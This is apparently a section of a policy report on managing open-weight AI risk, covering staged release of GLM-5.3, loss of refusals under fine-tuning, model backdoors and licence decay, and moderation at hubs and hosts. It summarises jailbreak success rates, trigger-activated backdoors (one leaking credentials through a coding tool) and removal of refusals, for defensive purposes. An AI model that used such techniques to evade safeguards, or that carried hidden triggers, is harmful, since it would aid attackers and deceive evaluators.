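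Two weeks was much too short to repair the software. At launch, Z.ai reported that its work with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, of which 53 were public. Maintainers would have had to fix and disclose about 170 a day to finish the rest before the weights came out. Some may already have had fixes waiting, and others may be trivial, but a two-week head start could protect only a few high-priority systems.

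The delay also couldn't keep Z.ai's main safeguards in place after the release. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

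A test by Anthropic suggests that the refusals were weak even without fine-tuning. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts its own cyber models, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

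*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Google Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. Researchers also got the smaller Flash model to combine two known flaws into an exploit, using public information about the flaws, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. When Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, the model kept most of its normal abilities.

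Z.ai argues that defenders need this capability too. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted advanced cyber defence to reach small security teams and open-source developers, and that it planned to audit selected projects and give them access to its models. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the model can help defenders. Helping defenders is a good reason to offer the hosted service and the audits, but Z.ai could have continued both for months without releasing the weights. To justify publishing the weights at the end of August, Z.ai would have to show that this gave defenders something hosting couldn't, such as a way to investigate an attack privately, and that the benefit outweighed what attackers gained.

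The delay still set a useful precedent. A researcher at Concordia AI, Z.ai's partner in the framework, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The precedent makes it easier to ask the next developer for a delay and for evidence of what happened during it.

### Conditions for the next stage

Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance. Thinking Machines proposes that each stage should depend on evidence from the one before:

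- Vetted defenders get early access through an API, so that they can find weaknesses and repair their systems.
- Some of them also get to fine-tune the model on the company's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine the weights and the model's internal activity.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the company can still respond.
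- The company publishes the weights if the results support it.

Fine-tuning on the company's servers allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but the company can still monitor the work and close an account. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so the proposal suits its business, though that doesn't make the stage less useful. It says the sequence need not end in open weights, and that a model it holds back now may become safe to publish as defences improve.

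This is a better plan than a fixed delay, but it isn't yet a standard anyone could hold the company to. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't settled what evidence would justify the next stage, which changes should pause a release or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Inkling was also an easy first case because it was much less capable than the leading models. The plan will get a harder test when the company has a model that leads on a dangerous capability and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

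Most of the evidence has to come from the hosted stages, because a developer sees little after releasing the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. Promising to release the weights and then watch for problems is therefore a poor substitute for hosting the model for longer.

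A useful condition specifies a measurement, a threshold and someone outside the company who will check it. For a model like GLM-5.3, the developer might promise to publish only after the maintainers of the 50 most widely used affected projects had fixed the severe flaws the model found. It might also require an outside team to fine-tune the model and confirm that its exploit score stayed below a stated limit. If the score exceeded that limit, the developer would keep the model on its own servers. Tse and colleagues add that developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the tools or the release channel. Retesting is needed because cyber scores can rise a lot without a new base model, as GLM-5.3's did.

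### Signs of a badly run release

A regulator, or a company thinking of building on the model, can look for these warning signs before the weights come out:

- The developer has fixed the publication date but named no result that would change it.
- Its safety report covers only the model as released, with no test of a modified version.
- It calls the marginal risk small on the strength of one test, or by comparison with a closed model that attackers can't use freely.
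- Most of the safeguards it lists are filters and monitors that will stay on its own servers.
- It relies on tests of an earlier version, although it has since trained the model further or given it new tools.
- A smaller version with many of the same abilities is coming out under looser terms.
- No outside team has attacked the model, or the team needs the developer's permission to publish what it found.
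- Maintainers are still waiting for details of serious flaws that the model has already found in their software.

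## Modifying a model and keeping its safeguards

Many companies change an open-weight model before they use it. The bookshop might fine-tune a downloaded model on its old help-desk conversations so that it answers in the shop's style. Fine-tuning makes the shop a downstream modifier and can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. The shop can't stop other people from removing refusals on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions thousands of text models altered in this way. But the shop can prevent or repair much of the accidental damage to its own model.

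### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first demonstrated the accidental loss in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and trained them for one pass through public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and the table shows the share that got a 5.

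| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for each model vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

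Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget part of its earlier safety training, or training it to be more helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. Help-desk logs seem likely to have a similar effect, since they contain thousands of cooperative replies and hardly any refusals.

Llama-2 generally lost more of its safety when the researchers made larger adjustments at each training step or used smaller batches, but extra passes through the data did not always reduce safety further. Protection against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more consistently than protection in other categories.

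Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages can't predict what would happen to GLM-5.3 or Inkling. But the unintended loss of safeguards during fine-tuning still concerns people who work on current models, and Tse and colleagues list it among the main accident risks of open weights.

Modifiers also merge and compress models. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, often by storing each weight less precisely. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia warn in joint guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's safeguards even if the model still does its job as well as before. Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise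 deployments*. A modifier could easily assume that merging and compression don't affect safety, because neither has to involve new training.

Help Net Security gives no figures for how much safety is lost through merging or compression, and the results for fine-tuning can't be used in their place. Anyone who modifies a model therefore needs to test the exact file they will run. If the bookshop plans to use a compressed version, safety results for the full-size model are not enough.

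### Three places to make the change

A modifier can change a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, or change an open-weight model on a managed platform or on its own machines. On a managed platform such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, the customer supplies the data and the platform runs the training. The table shows which checks are possible in each place, though a given service may not carry them out.

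| Check | Closed model, developer's service | Open-weight model, managed platform | Open-weight model, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer can screen the examples and reject some | Platform can do the same | Modifier screens its own data |
| Training | Developer can limit the settings and add refusal examples to every job | Platform can set safe defaults or require them | Modifier chooses everything |
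| Finished model | Developer can test it and decline to serve it | Platform can test it before serving it or handing over the weights | Modifier tests it, if anyone does |
| Use | Developer's filters and monitoring stay in place | Platform's filters apply only while it serves the model | Modifier has to supply filters and monitoring |

Customers had very little control over OpenAI's fine-tuning service when Qi and colleagues used it in 2023. They could upload data and choose the number of passes through it, and OpenAI then served the new model without releasing its weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost more of its safety than Llama-2 did when each was fine-tuned on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. A developer that controls the whole training process can still produce a less safe model if it doesn't test the result.

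Screening the training data is weak protection alone. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful training examples. The tools flagged between 4% and 17% of the requests and between 17% and 27% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples, so better screening was possible at the time. But even the best screening would pass a dataset like Alpaca, because a model can lose safeguards without training on any openly harmful example. Testing the finished model is therefore more important. Screening also requires the developer to inspect the customer's data, which may be unacceptable to a hospital or a law firm.

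A managed platform for open-weight models has less power to enforce its checks. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that customers can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker and that its full weights are also on Hugging Face. Anyone Tinker turned away could download the model and train it elsewhere. This seriously weakens the platform's checks against deliberate abuse, but it matters much less for accidents, because someone modifying the model in good faith has no reason to avoid a test that would find a fault in their product.

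A modifier that works on its own machines gets the most privacy but also has the most work to do. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that self-hosted models may come without the indemnity (a promise to cover certain legal losses) that many hosted services provide.

### A working order

Whichever place the modifier chooses, it can follow the same order:

1. Verify the file's origin and signature. On a closed service, record the exact model version instead.
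2. Run safety tests on the unmodified model and keep the prompts, settings and results.
3. Make the change, and keep a record of the data and training settings.
4. Repeat the same tests on the modified model.
5. Restore any safeguards it has lost, then test again.
6. Add system-level safeguards and test the complete system.
7. Document the change and pass on the licence terms.

The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance supports several of these steps, particularly the first and the sixth. It groups the risks of enterprise models into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and 30 narrower types. Anyone modifying a model could use these as a checklist for testing.

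Both companies profit when businesses adopt open-weight models. Microsoft rents out computing power and sells security software, and Nvidia sells the chips. Both signed the industry letter against prohibiting open weights, which Microsoft published in July in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia also expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. These interests are a good reason to be sceptical of any claim by either company that its controls make open models safe enough. They are a weaker reason to reject the companies' advice, since much of it would mean more work for customers before they deploy a model.

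### Verifying the file before testing it

Under the guidance, companies should find out where a model came from before they test what it does ("establish provenance before behavior"), because someone may have altered or repackaged the download since its developer released it.

A cryptographic signature can reveal such changes. The publisher computes a short code, called a hash, from the model file and signs it with a private key. The bookshop computes the hash of its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes will differ.

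A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but not that the model is safe. It also covers only that file, so the bookshop needs to sign its own version after fine-tuning. Many models have no signature. For these, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to record the file's integrity as an open risk rather than treat good test results as proof that the file is unaltered.

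Test results can't settle whether a modified model has kept its safeguards, because the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested it without the trigger. It gave answers rated at the highest level of harmfulness to 4.2% of requests, compared with 1.8% for the original model. When they added the trigger words, the rate rose to 63.3%. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could easily have approved the model.

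Help Net Security describes a more recent case in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's Codex coding tool and supplied the trigger, the model handed over a project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A signature would expose either backdoor if someone added it after the developer signed the file, but not if the model already had it.

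A model file can also be dangerous before the model runs. Some developers distribute models in the Pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating a model hub's scan as a guarantee of safety. It is safer to use a format that stores only the weights, such as safetensors, and to open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine.

### Why a task score misses the loss

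Suppose the bookshop tests its model on 1,000 customer questions and 1,000 harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning (the numbers are invented).

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer questions answered correctly | 84% | 92% |
| Harmful requests refused | 97% | 81% |
| Harmful requests answered | 3% | 19% |

At a refusal rate of 81%, the model now complies with 190 of the harmful requests, more than six times the 30 it complied with before.

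If the shop had run only the customer questions, it would have seen an eight-point improvement and released the model. Those questions include nothing the model should refuse, so the score stays the same whether its refusals work or not. Adding a few harmful requests to the test and reporting a single overall score would hardly help. With 950 customer questions and 50 harmful requests, that score would rise from 84.65% to 91.45%, even though the model had become much less safe. The shop should report the two results separately and set a minimum for each before it starts.

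It should also divide the harmful requests by category, because Qi and colleagues found uneven losses across categories. Suppose there are ten categories with 100 requests each, and the model still refuses 81% of requests overall. If it refuses 97% in eight categories, it refuses only 17% in the other two. A shop that takes payments would have a serious problem if fraud were one of those two.

A third set of tests should contain harmless requests that look harmful, such as a customer asking for a crime novel about poisoning. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Nvidia developed Model Risk Bench with Microsoft and other partners and launched it on 1 December 2026. It offers shared tests and further training to reduce the risks they reveal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bench's list of risks also feeds into a public index, run by the benchmarking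 company Artificial Analysis, that tests both harmful and legitimate requests. Shared tests make it easier to compare models, but the shop should also keep some private ones, because developers may train their models to do well on public tests.

Small tests can detect only a large weakening of a model's safeguards. With 100 harmful requests, a rise in compliance from 3% to 19% is very unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 3% to 5% could easily be. A test would need 1,000 or more requests to give much confidence in a change that small.

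The shop will probably have to produce the "before" results itself. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed evaluation approaches, and most met none.

### Restoring what the change removed

One remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without refusal examples, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with the most harmful grade from 5.5% to 31.8%. The share was 21.8% with 250 refusal examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, still well above the original level. The researchers point out that the original model had gone through more elaborate safety training, which a few hundred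 examples may not replace.

The bookshop could also make smaller adjustments at each training step, use larger batches, or go back to an earlier version from the same training run that kept more of its refusals. If the aim is to answer delivery questions accurately, a system prompt and a search tool might be enough, without changing the weights or the trained refusals.

Suppose refusal examples bring the shop's model back up from refusing 81% of harmful requests to refusing 93%, but lower its task accuracy by one point. The model now answers 7% of harmful requests. If the shop adds a filter that stops 80% of those answers, 1.4% get through. With the filter but without the refusal examples, 3.8% would get through, more than the 3% that the original model answered with no filter. These figures assume that the filter stops the same share of harmful answers from both versions of the model. In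 practice, a well-disguised request may get past both the model and the filter, so the sixth step includes a test of the complete system.

Microsoft and Nvidia recommend several such layers, including input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Their reason is that a company can update a filter much sooner than it can retrain and redistribute a model. They also advise companies to keep watching for newly reported flaws and for changes to the repositories that distribute their models.

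Tse and colleagues note that when a developer fixes a flaw in the original model, the fix reaches derivatives only if downstream developers adopt it. To adopt it, the bookshop would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model and run all the tests again, which is much easier if it has kept its data and settings.

Documentation for a modified model should name the exact base model and its hash, describe the data and method used, and give safety results from before and after the change. It should also state which filters were running during the tests, so that nobody mistakes the whole system's score for the model's own. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which analysed 500 model cards, argues that a card works best alongside an acceptable use policy and a licence. Good records also help others trace a faulty derivative,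 and they will matter if the change is large enough to give the modifier some of a developer's legal duties.

### Use restrictions in derivatives

Some licences prohibit particular uses of a model, such as surveillance, weapons or fraud, and anyone who builds on the model is expected to pass the restriction on. ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* cites Meta's Llama 2, whose licence contains an acceptable use policy and a commercial restriction. Many newer models have fewer conditions. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* lists Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and GLM-5 under MIT. But terms can change within a model family, so a modifier should read the licence for the exact version it downloads. Z.ai, for example, added a security review for large companies to GLM-5.3's licence.

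These restrictions often disappear from view as people modify and republish models. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They found 1,916 original models with restrictions on use and traced 133,812 descendants within ten steps, each step being a modification such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. They used software to classify the licence texts, and it was right for 95% of a sample of 200 they checked.

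The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, that share falls to roughly 2^(−*h*/1.31) after *h* steps, or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could use the public documents of a model and its ancestors to judge which terms applied to it. They define a "governance horizon" as the point at which this is possible for fewer than 20% of models, and they place it at seven steps. This figure overstates the system's durability, because after a single step an outsider could make the judgement for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 9% by the seventh.

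Licence terms are lost mainly because they don't carry over automatically when someone changes a model's weights. Each modifier has to restate them, and many leave the licence field blank. Merging adds another difficulty because the parent models' terms may conflict. When only some parents had use restrictions, 6.6% of merged models ended up with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had them. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

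For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public library of Python software, where packages list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. They scored licences from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for the strictest. Starting from packages that scored 1, the average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 over the next three. The comparison is rough, because using a software package is different from altering a model's weights, but it suggests that licence information can persist when people share their work openly.

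The researchers simulated two ways Hugging Face could improve its licence labels. Automatically copying a parent's licence to its descendants did not move the horizon unless Hugging Face applied the rule to more than half of the unlabelled models, because many of them had no labelled ancestor to copy from. Requiring every model to declare a licence had an effect at lower levels of enforcement, moving the average horizon from 7 steps to 8.5 at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, though the last figure varied widely between simulations. Part of this gain arises because the simulation labels a model as restricted when no ancestor has a known licence, which gives the auditor a definite answer but not necessarily the right one.

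The study measures only what people can find in public documents, so a restriction may still legally bind the bookshop even if the last three people to modify the model never mentioned it. Before the shop fine-tunes a derivative, it should read every licence from that derivative back to the original release. If it publishes its own version, it should include the restrictions that still apply in both the licence file and the model card.

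## Controls at model hubs and hosted inference services

If the bookshop publishes its fine-tuned model, it will probably upload the file to a model hub such as Hugging Face. The hub learns almost nothing about how people use the file after downloading it, whereas a hosted inference service receives every request and can intervene while someone is using the model.

| Moment | Model hub | Hosted inference service |
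|---|---|---|
| Before offering a model | Check the uploader, the files and the description | Choose which models to run, and test them |
| When someone wants access | Require an account, acceptance of the licence or the uploader's approval | Verify the customer and set limits for each account |
| When someone makes a harmful request | Nothing, because the request never reaches the hub | Block it, log it or send it for review |
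| When the model produces text or an image | Nothing | Add a watermark or a label showing that AI made it |
| After abuse | Remove the file, though existing copies survive | Close the account or stop running the model |

Hugging Face is a model hub that also sells hosting, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe in *Moderating model marketplaces*. Its Inference Endpoints product runs a customer's chosen model on Hugging Face's machines, and its Spaces let people share small web applications built on a model. The company can therefore stop running a model for visitors while still letting them download it, or remove the model altogether.

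### From upload to removal

A hub can first act when someone uploads a model. Gorwa and Veale compared marketplaces in November 2023 and found that some, including Google's Kaggle Models, made uploaders apply through a form. A form lets staff ask what a model is for before anyone downloads it, but reviewing every upload this way would be hard for Hugging Face, the largest hub. It had just over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, and Xu and colleagues counted more than two million public ones in October 2025.

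Automated scans can cover that volume. They can check for malware, suspicious words in a model's description and exact copies of files the hub has already removed. Changing a single weight defeats the check for exact copies. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer which base model a derivative came from, and watermarks in the weights that help identify altered copies. A hub could use these to find new versions of a removed model, or derivatives whose uploaders have dropped the original's restrictions. A determined uploader can evade both methods, and neither reveals whether a model is harmful.

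Hugging Face also lets uploaders gate downloads, so that people must accept the licence and share the contact details from their accounts before they get the file. Courts generally give more weight to terms that someone has actively accepted, and the uploader gets a list of people to warn if the model proves faulty. But contact details don't prove who someone is, and anyone who downloads the file can repost it elsewhere. Gating is worth using to deter casual users, though it does little to stop a determined abuser.

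Instead of removing a model, a hub can put a warning on its page or leave it out of search results and lists of popular models. This suits models with a legitimate specialist use, since a researcher who has the link can still reach them. The hub should tell the uploader when it does this, because a fall in search ranking is easy to miss and therefore hard to appeal.

Removing a model is the strongest step, but it doesn't affect the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Removing a model that popular would make it harder for new users to get, but would leave a very large number of copies in circulation.

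### GPT-4chan and Hugging Face's first rules

Hugging Face wrote most of its early rules in response to a prank. In 2022, the YouTuber and machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open-weight language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for far-right hate. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on the board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it on the site. When a graduate student prompted it with harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur in one trial and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

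Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, only a general right to remove any content it had concerns about. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, criticised the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the playground and one-click deployment. Staff later decided to block access completely.

Delangue's first suggestion, turning off the playground, made good use of Hugging Face's two roles of hosting models and running them. It would have stopped casual visitors from producing abuse on the company's machines, while still letting people who study hate speech download the model. The full block prevented more misuse, but GPT-J and the posts were both public, so someone with the right skills could rebuild the model. That reduces both the block's benefit and the harm it did to research.

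The company's August 2022 policy set rules for comments and discussions, but for models the company offered only a public discussion and asked for feedback. In June 2023 it replaced the policy with a single list of restricted content that also covered models. Staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

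A moderator can judge whether a picture breaks the rules, but cannot review every picture a model might produce, because there could be millions and most have not been generated yet.

Models are hard for hubs to check partly because they can contain material nobody can see by opening the file. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a hub may be storing private or illegal text without knowing it. Models also combine what they have learned. A language model might assemble a biography of a private person from scattered posts, and an audio model might imitate someone's voice saying things they never said. Searching the training data might not reveal either problem, because no single document contains the result.

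A model is also a tool, and many tools have good and bad uses. GitHub, for example, has hosted software that puts a face from one video onto another. People can use it for political satire or to make sexual images of someone without consent. Gorwa and Veale set out three ways a hub could judge such a tool:

- By its intended use, based on its name and description. This is the cheapest method, but an uploader can write an innocent description.
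- By actual misuse, once the hub learns of it. This gives the best evidence, but only after someone has been harmed, and the hub depends on other people to report it.
- By its likely uses, given what it can do. This could prevent harm, but the hub has to test the model and predict how people will behave. Applied strictly, it would rule out most capable general-purpose models.

Hugging Face's 2023 list mixed these standards. It restricted some content for its intended purpose, some for the harm it caused, and some for what it "promotes", which could refer to either purpose or harm.

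The choice of standard matters a great deal on Civitai, a marketplace for image-generation models that Gorwa and Veale chose to study as perhaps the largest and fastest-growing of its kind. People were using its tools to make large amounts of non-consensual sexual imagery and material that infringed copyright. Many models on such sites are versions of a general image generator that users have tuned to a particular style or subject. A hub can reasonably require a real person's consent for a model tuned to reproduce their face, without predicting every image the model will make, but it can't apply that rule to the underlying general model, which can generate almost anything.

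A hub needs test results as well as a description to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government institutes tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks in July 2026. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. A hub that removed Kimi K3 as a hacking tool would have overestimated its abilities, at least on this test. The result does not justify treating GLM-5.3 as equally limited, because that model built complete exploits in Anthropic's tests a few weeks later.

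### Private companies as rule-makers

Hugging Face also promises in its policy to act against models that violate an "applicable license", which means enforcing rules that other people wrote. In 2023 the company removed two voice models that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Staff cited the underlying software's licence, which prohibited using it for religious or political activities. Hugging Face published a partly redacted request for one removal and no request for the other. After journalists covered a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more of the request and said it came from the rights holder. It remains unclear whether officials had pressured that person.

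GitHub had received very similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021, based on Chinese law rather than a licence. People in Europe could still reach many of the listed projects, so GitHub apparently refused to remove the software worldwide.

The Xi case shows a danger in letting a hub enforce whatever terms an uploader chooses. Hugging Face accepts any licence, and some contain conditions that its staff can hardly be expected to interpret. One licence prohibits harm to "living beings", and another, available only in Chinese, requires users to obey Chinese law. A hub could reduce the problem by enforcing only a short list of standard use restrictions on its own initiative. For any other term, it could wait for a complaint from the rights holder, publish the complaint and let the uploader answer.

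Ownership creates a different conflict of interest. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's demonstration code for attacking flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already using the flaws widely, so GitHub had a safety reason to act. But security researchers normally publish such code once a fix is available, and GitHub hosts many other attack tools, including code that exploits the flaw used in the global WannaCry ransomware attack. Critics suspected that Microsoft's interests had affected the decision.

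Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could raise the same suspicion. Nvidia sells the chips that most large models run on, and it would gain influence over which models are easiest to find and how the hub treats attack code aimed at Nvidia's software. Nothing suggests it plans to abuse this position, but Hugging Face would be wise to let someone outside the company review any removal that affects its owner or its owner's competitors.

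Consultation can also improve the rules. GitHub's draft policy after the Exchange dispute called for removing malware that supported ongoing attacks. After security researchers objected, GitHub narrowed the policy to cases in which attackers were using its own servers to deliver malware. That limit is sensible for code but doesn't work well for model hubs, because a downloaded model can help with an attack that never touches the hub. A hub with this rule would almost never act. The rule fits Hugging Face's hosted inference service much better, because an attacker could be running the model on the company's own machines.

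### Wrongful removal and harm to research

Hubs can also remove legitimate tools by mistake. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America asked GitHub to take down youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading online videos, saying that it broke a US law against bypassing copy protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after legal advice that it didn't bypass copy protection as the law defines it. The company set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such claims, and between June 2021 and September 2023 it offered legal help in more than 40 cases. Some developers may have declined this help because a formal reply under US law requires them to give their names.

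Few hubs could afford a legal dispute over every complaint, but basic human review costs less than one might expect. Suppose an automated scan wrongly flags 0.5% of the two million or so models on Hugging Face, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each (the error rate and review time are invented). Those 10,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Disputed cases would take much longer, and new uploads would add to the total, but a large hub has little excuse for letting software make final decisions.

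Removal can deprive researchers of models they need. A toxic model can help people build filters for hate speech, and a model with strong cyber skills can help investigate an attack, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. Gated access is usually better than removal when the main users are specialists. But someone then has to decide who counts as a researcher, and an uploader working alone would struggle to verify this. For the few models whose risk justifies the delay, a hub could vet applicants itself or accept approvals from universities and security organisations.

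The case for removing a model quickly is strongest when the model has hardly any legitimate use, such as one tuned to produce sexual images of children. Gorwa and Veale note that UK law on such images already covers computer data that can be converted into one, and they think a generative model could fall under that law in some circumstances.

### What hosts do by default

The published terms for a hosted open-weight model don't always show that the host has put safeguards around it. In its documentation for GLM-5.2, NVIDIA tells application developers to work with their own model teams to make sure the model suits their industry and to address "unforeseen product misuse". It also asks them to report risks and security flaws. NVIDIA may still apply checks of its own, but customers should plan to supply the main safeguards themselves.

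Z.ai says it screens requests and runs monitoring for GLM-5.3 on its own service, which suggests that it handles more of the safety work there.

Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints differ from both because customers can choose from a huge range of uploaded models. A host that offers a few dozen models can test each one, but a host that runs almost any model may serve some that its staff have never looked at. It therefore needs safeguards that work for any model, such as traffic filters and limits on new accounts.

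A host that relies on the model alone to refuse dangerous requests may let them through. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a more mixed pattern:

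| CAISI's test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks |
| 10 long tasks that involved building an exploit | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often, and in more detail, than the US models tested |

The cyber results probably differ because the requests were worded differently. GLM-5.2 seems to recognise a request that states a criminal purpose, but not the same work presented as an ordinary technical job. SaferAI's tasks may have been worded more like ordinary technical jobs.

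CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai or another host. It tested the US models with their developers' filters on. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show how well each developer trained its model to refuse, but it fairly represents what an attacker would face when using GLM-5.2 privately and the US models through their normal services. CAISI warns that results could differ on a hosted version of GLM-5.2.

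A host can add safeguards that the model itself lacks. Z.ai or any other company that serves GLM-5.2 could put a classifier that detects exploit work in front of it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models. A host that adds no safeguard is choosing to serve a model that will usually do exploit work when asked.

A host that copied Claude's strictness would also block people who test systems with permission, so it would need its own form of trusted access. Small hosts may be unable to afford customer checks, but they could share the cost by accepting verification that another host or an industry body has already done.

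Before signing a contract, the bookshop should ask its host which filters run by default, whether they cover every model, how long the host keeps logs and who responds to abuse reports. It should also ask whether the host runs the original weights or a compressed version. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself appears to serve one.

### How much misuse these points can reach

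Controls at hosts will reach more misuse if people can't easily run the model themselves. GLM-5.3's full weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Storing each number in half the space, as in the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran, would reduce this to around 750. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the smaller version would take at least six, and handling requests would take more. Nvidia lists sets of four of its newer Grace Blackwell units as test hardware for GLM-5.2. Most people who want to use a model of this size will therefore go to a host or rent machines from a cloud company.

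Hosts together have real influence over the largest models, but any single host has little, because a customer it bans can try another. If a model's five biggest hosts all filtered cyber requests, they might cover most of its ordinary traffic but miss the few customers who had looked for a host without a filter. Hosts could make it harder for banned customers to switch by sharing information about them, with safeguards to keep one company's mistake from spreading to the others.

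Hosting controls have little effect on smaller models, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, because more people can run them privately. Many image generators run on a good home computer, so hosting controls can do least about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, one of the harms with the clearest evidence. For image models, controls at the hub are more useful because many users depend on someone else to tune the model and make it easy to find.

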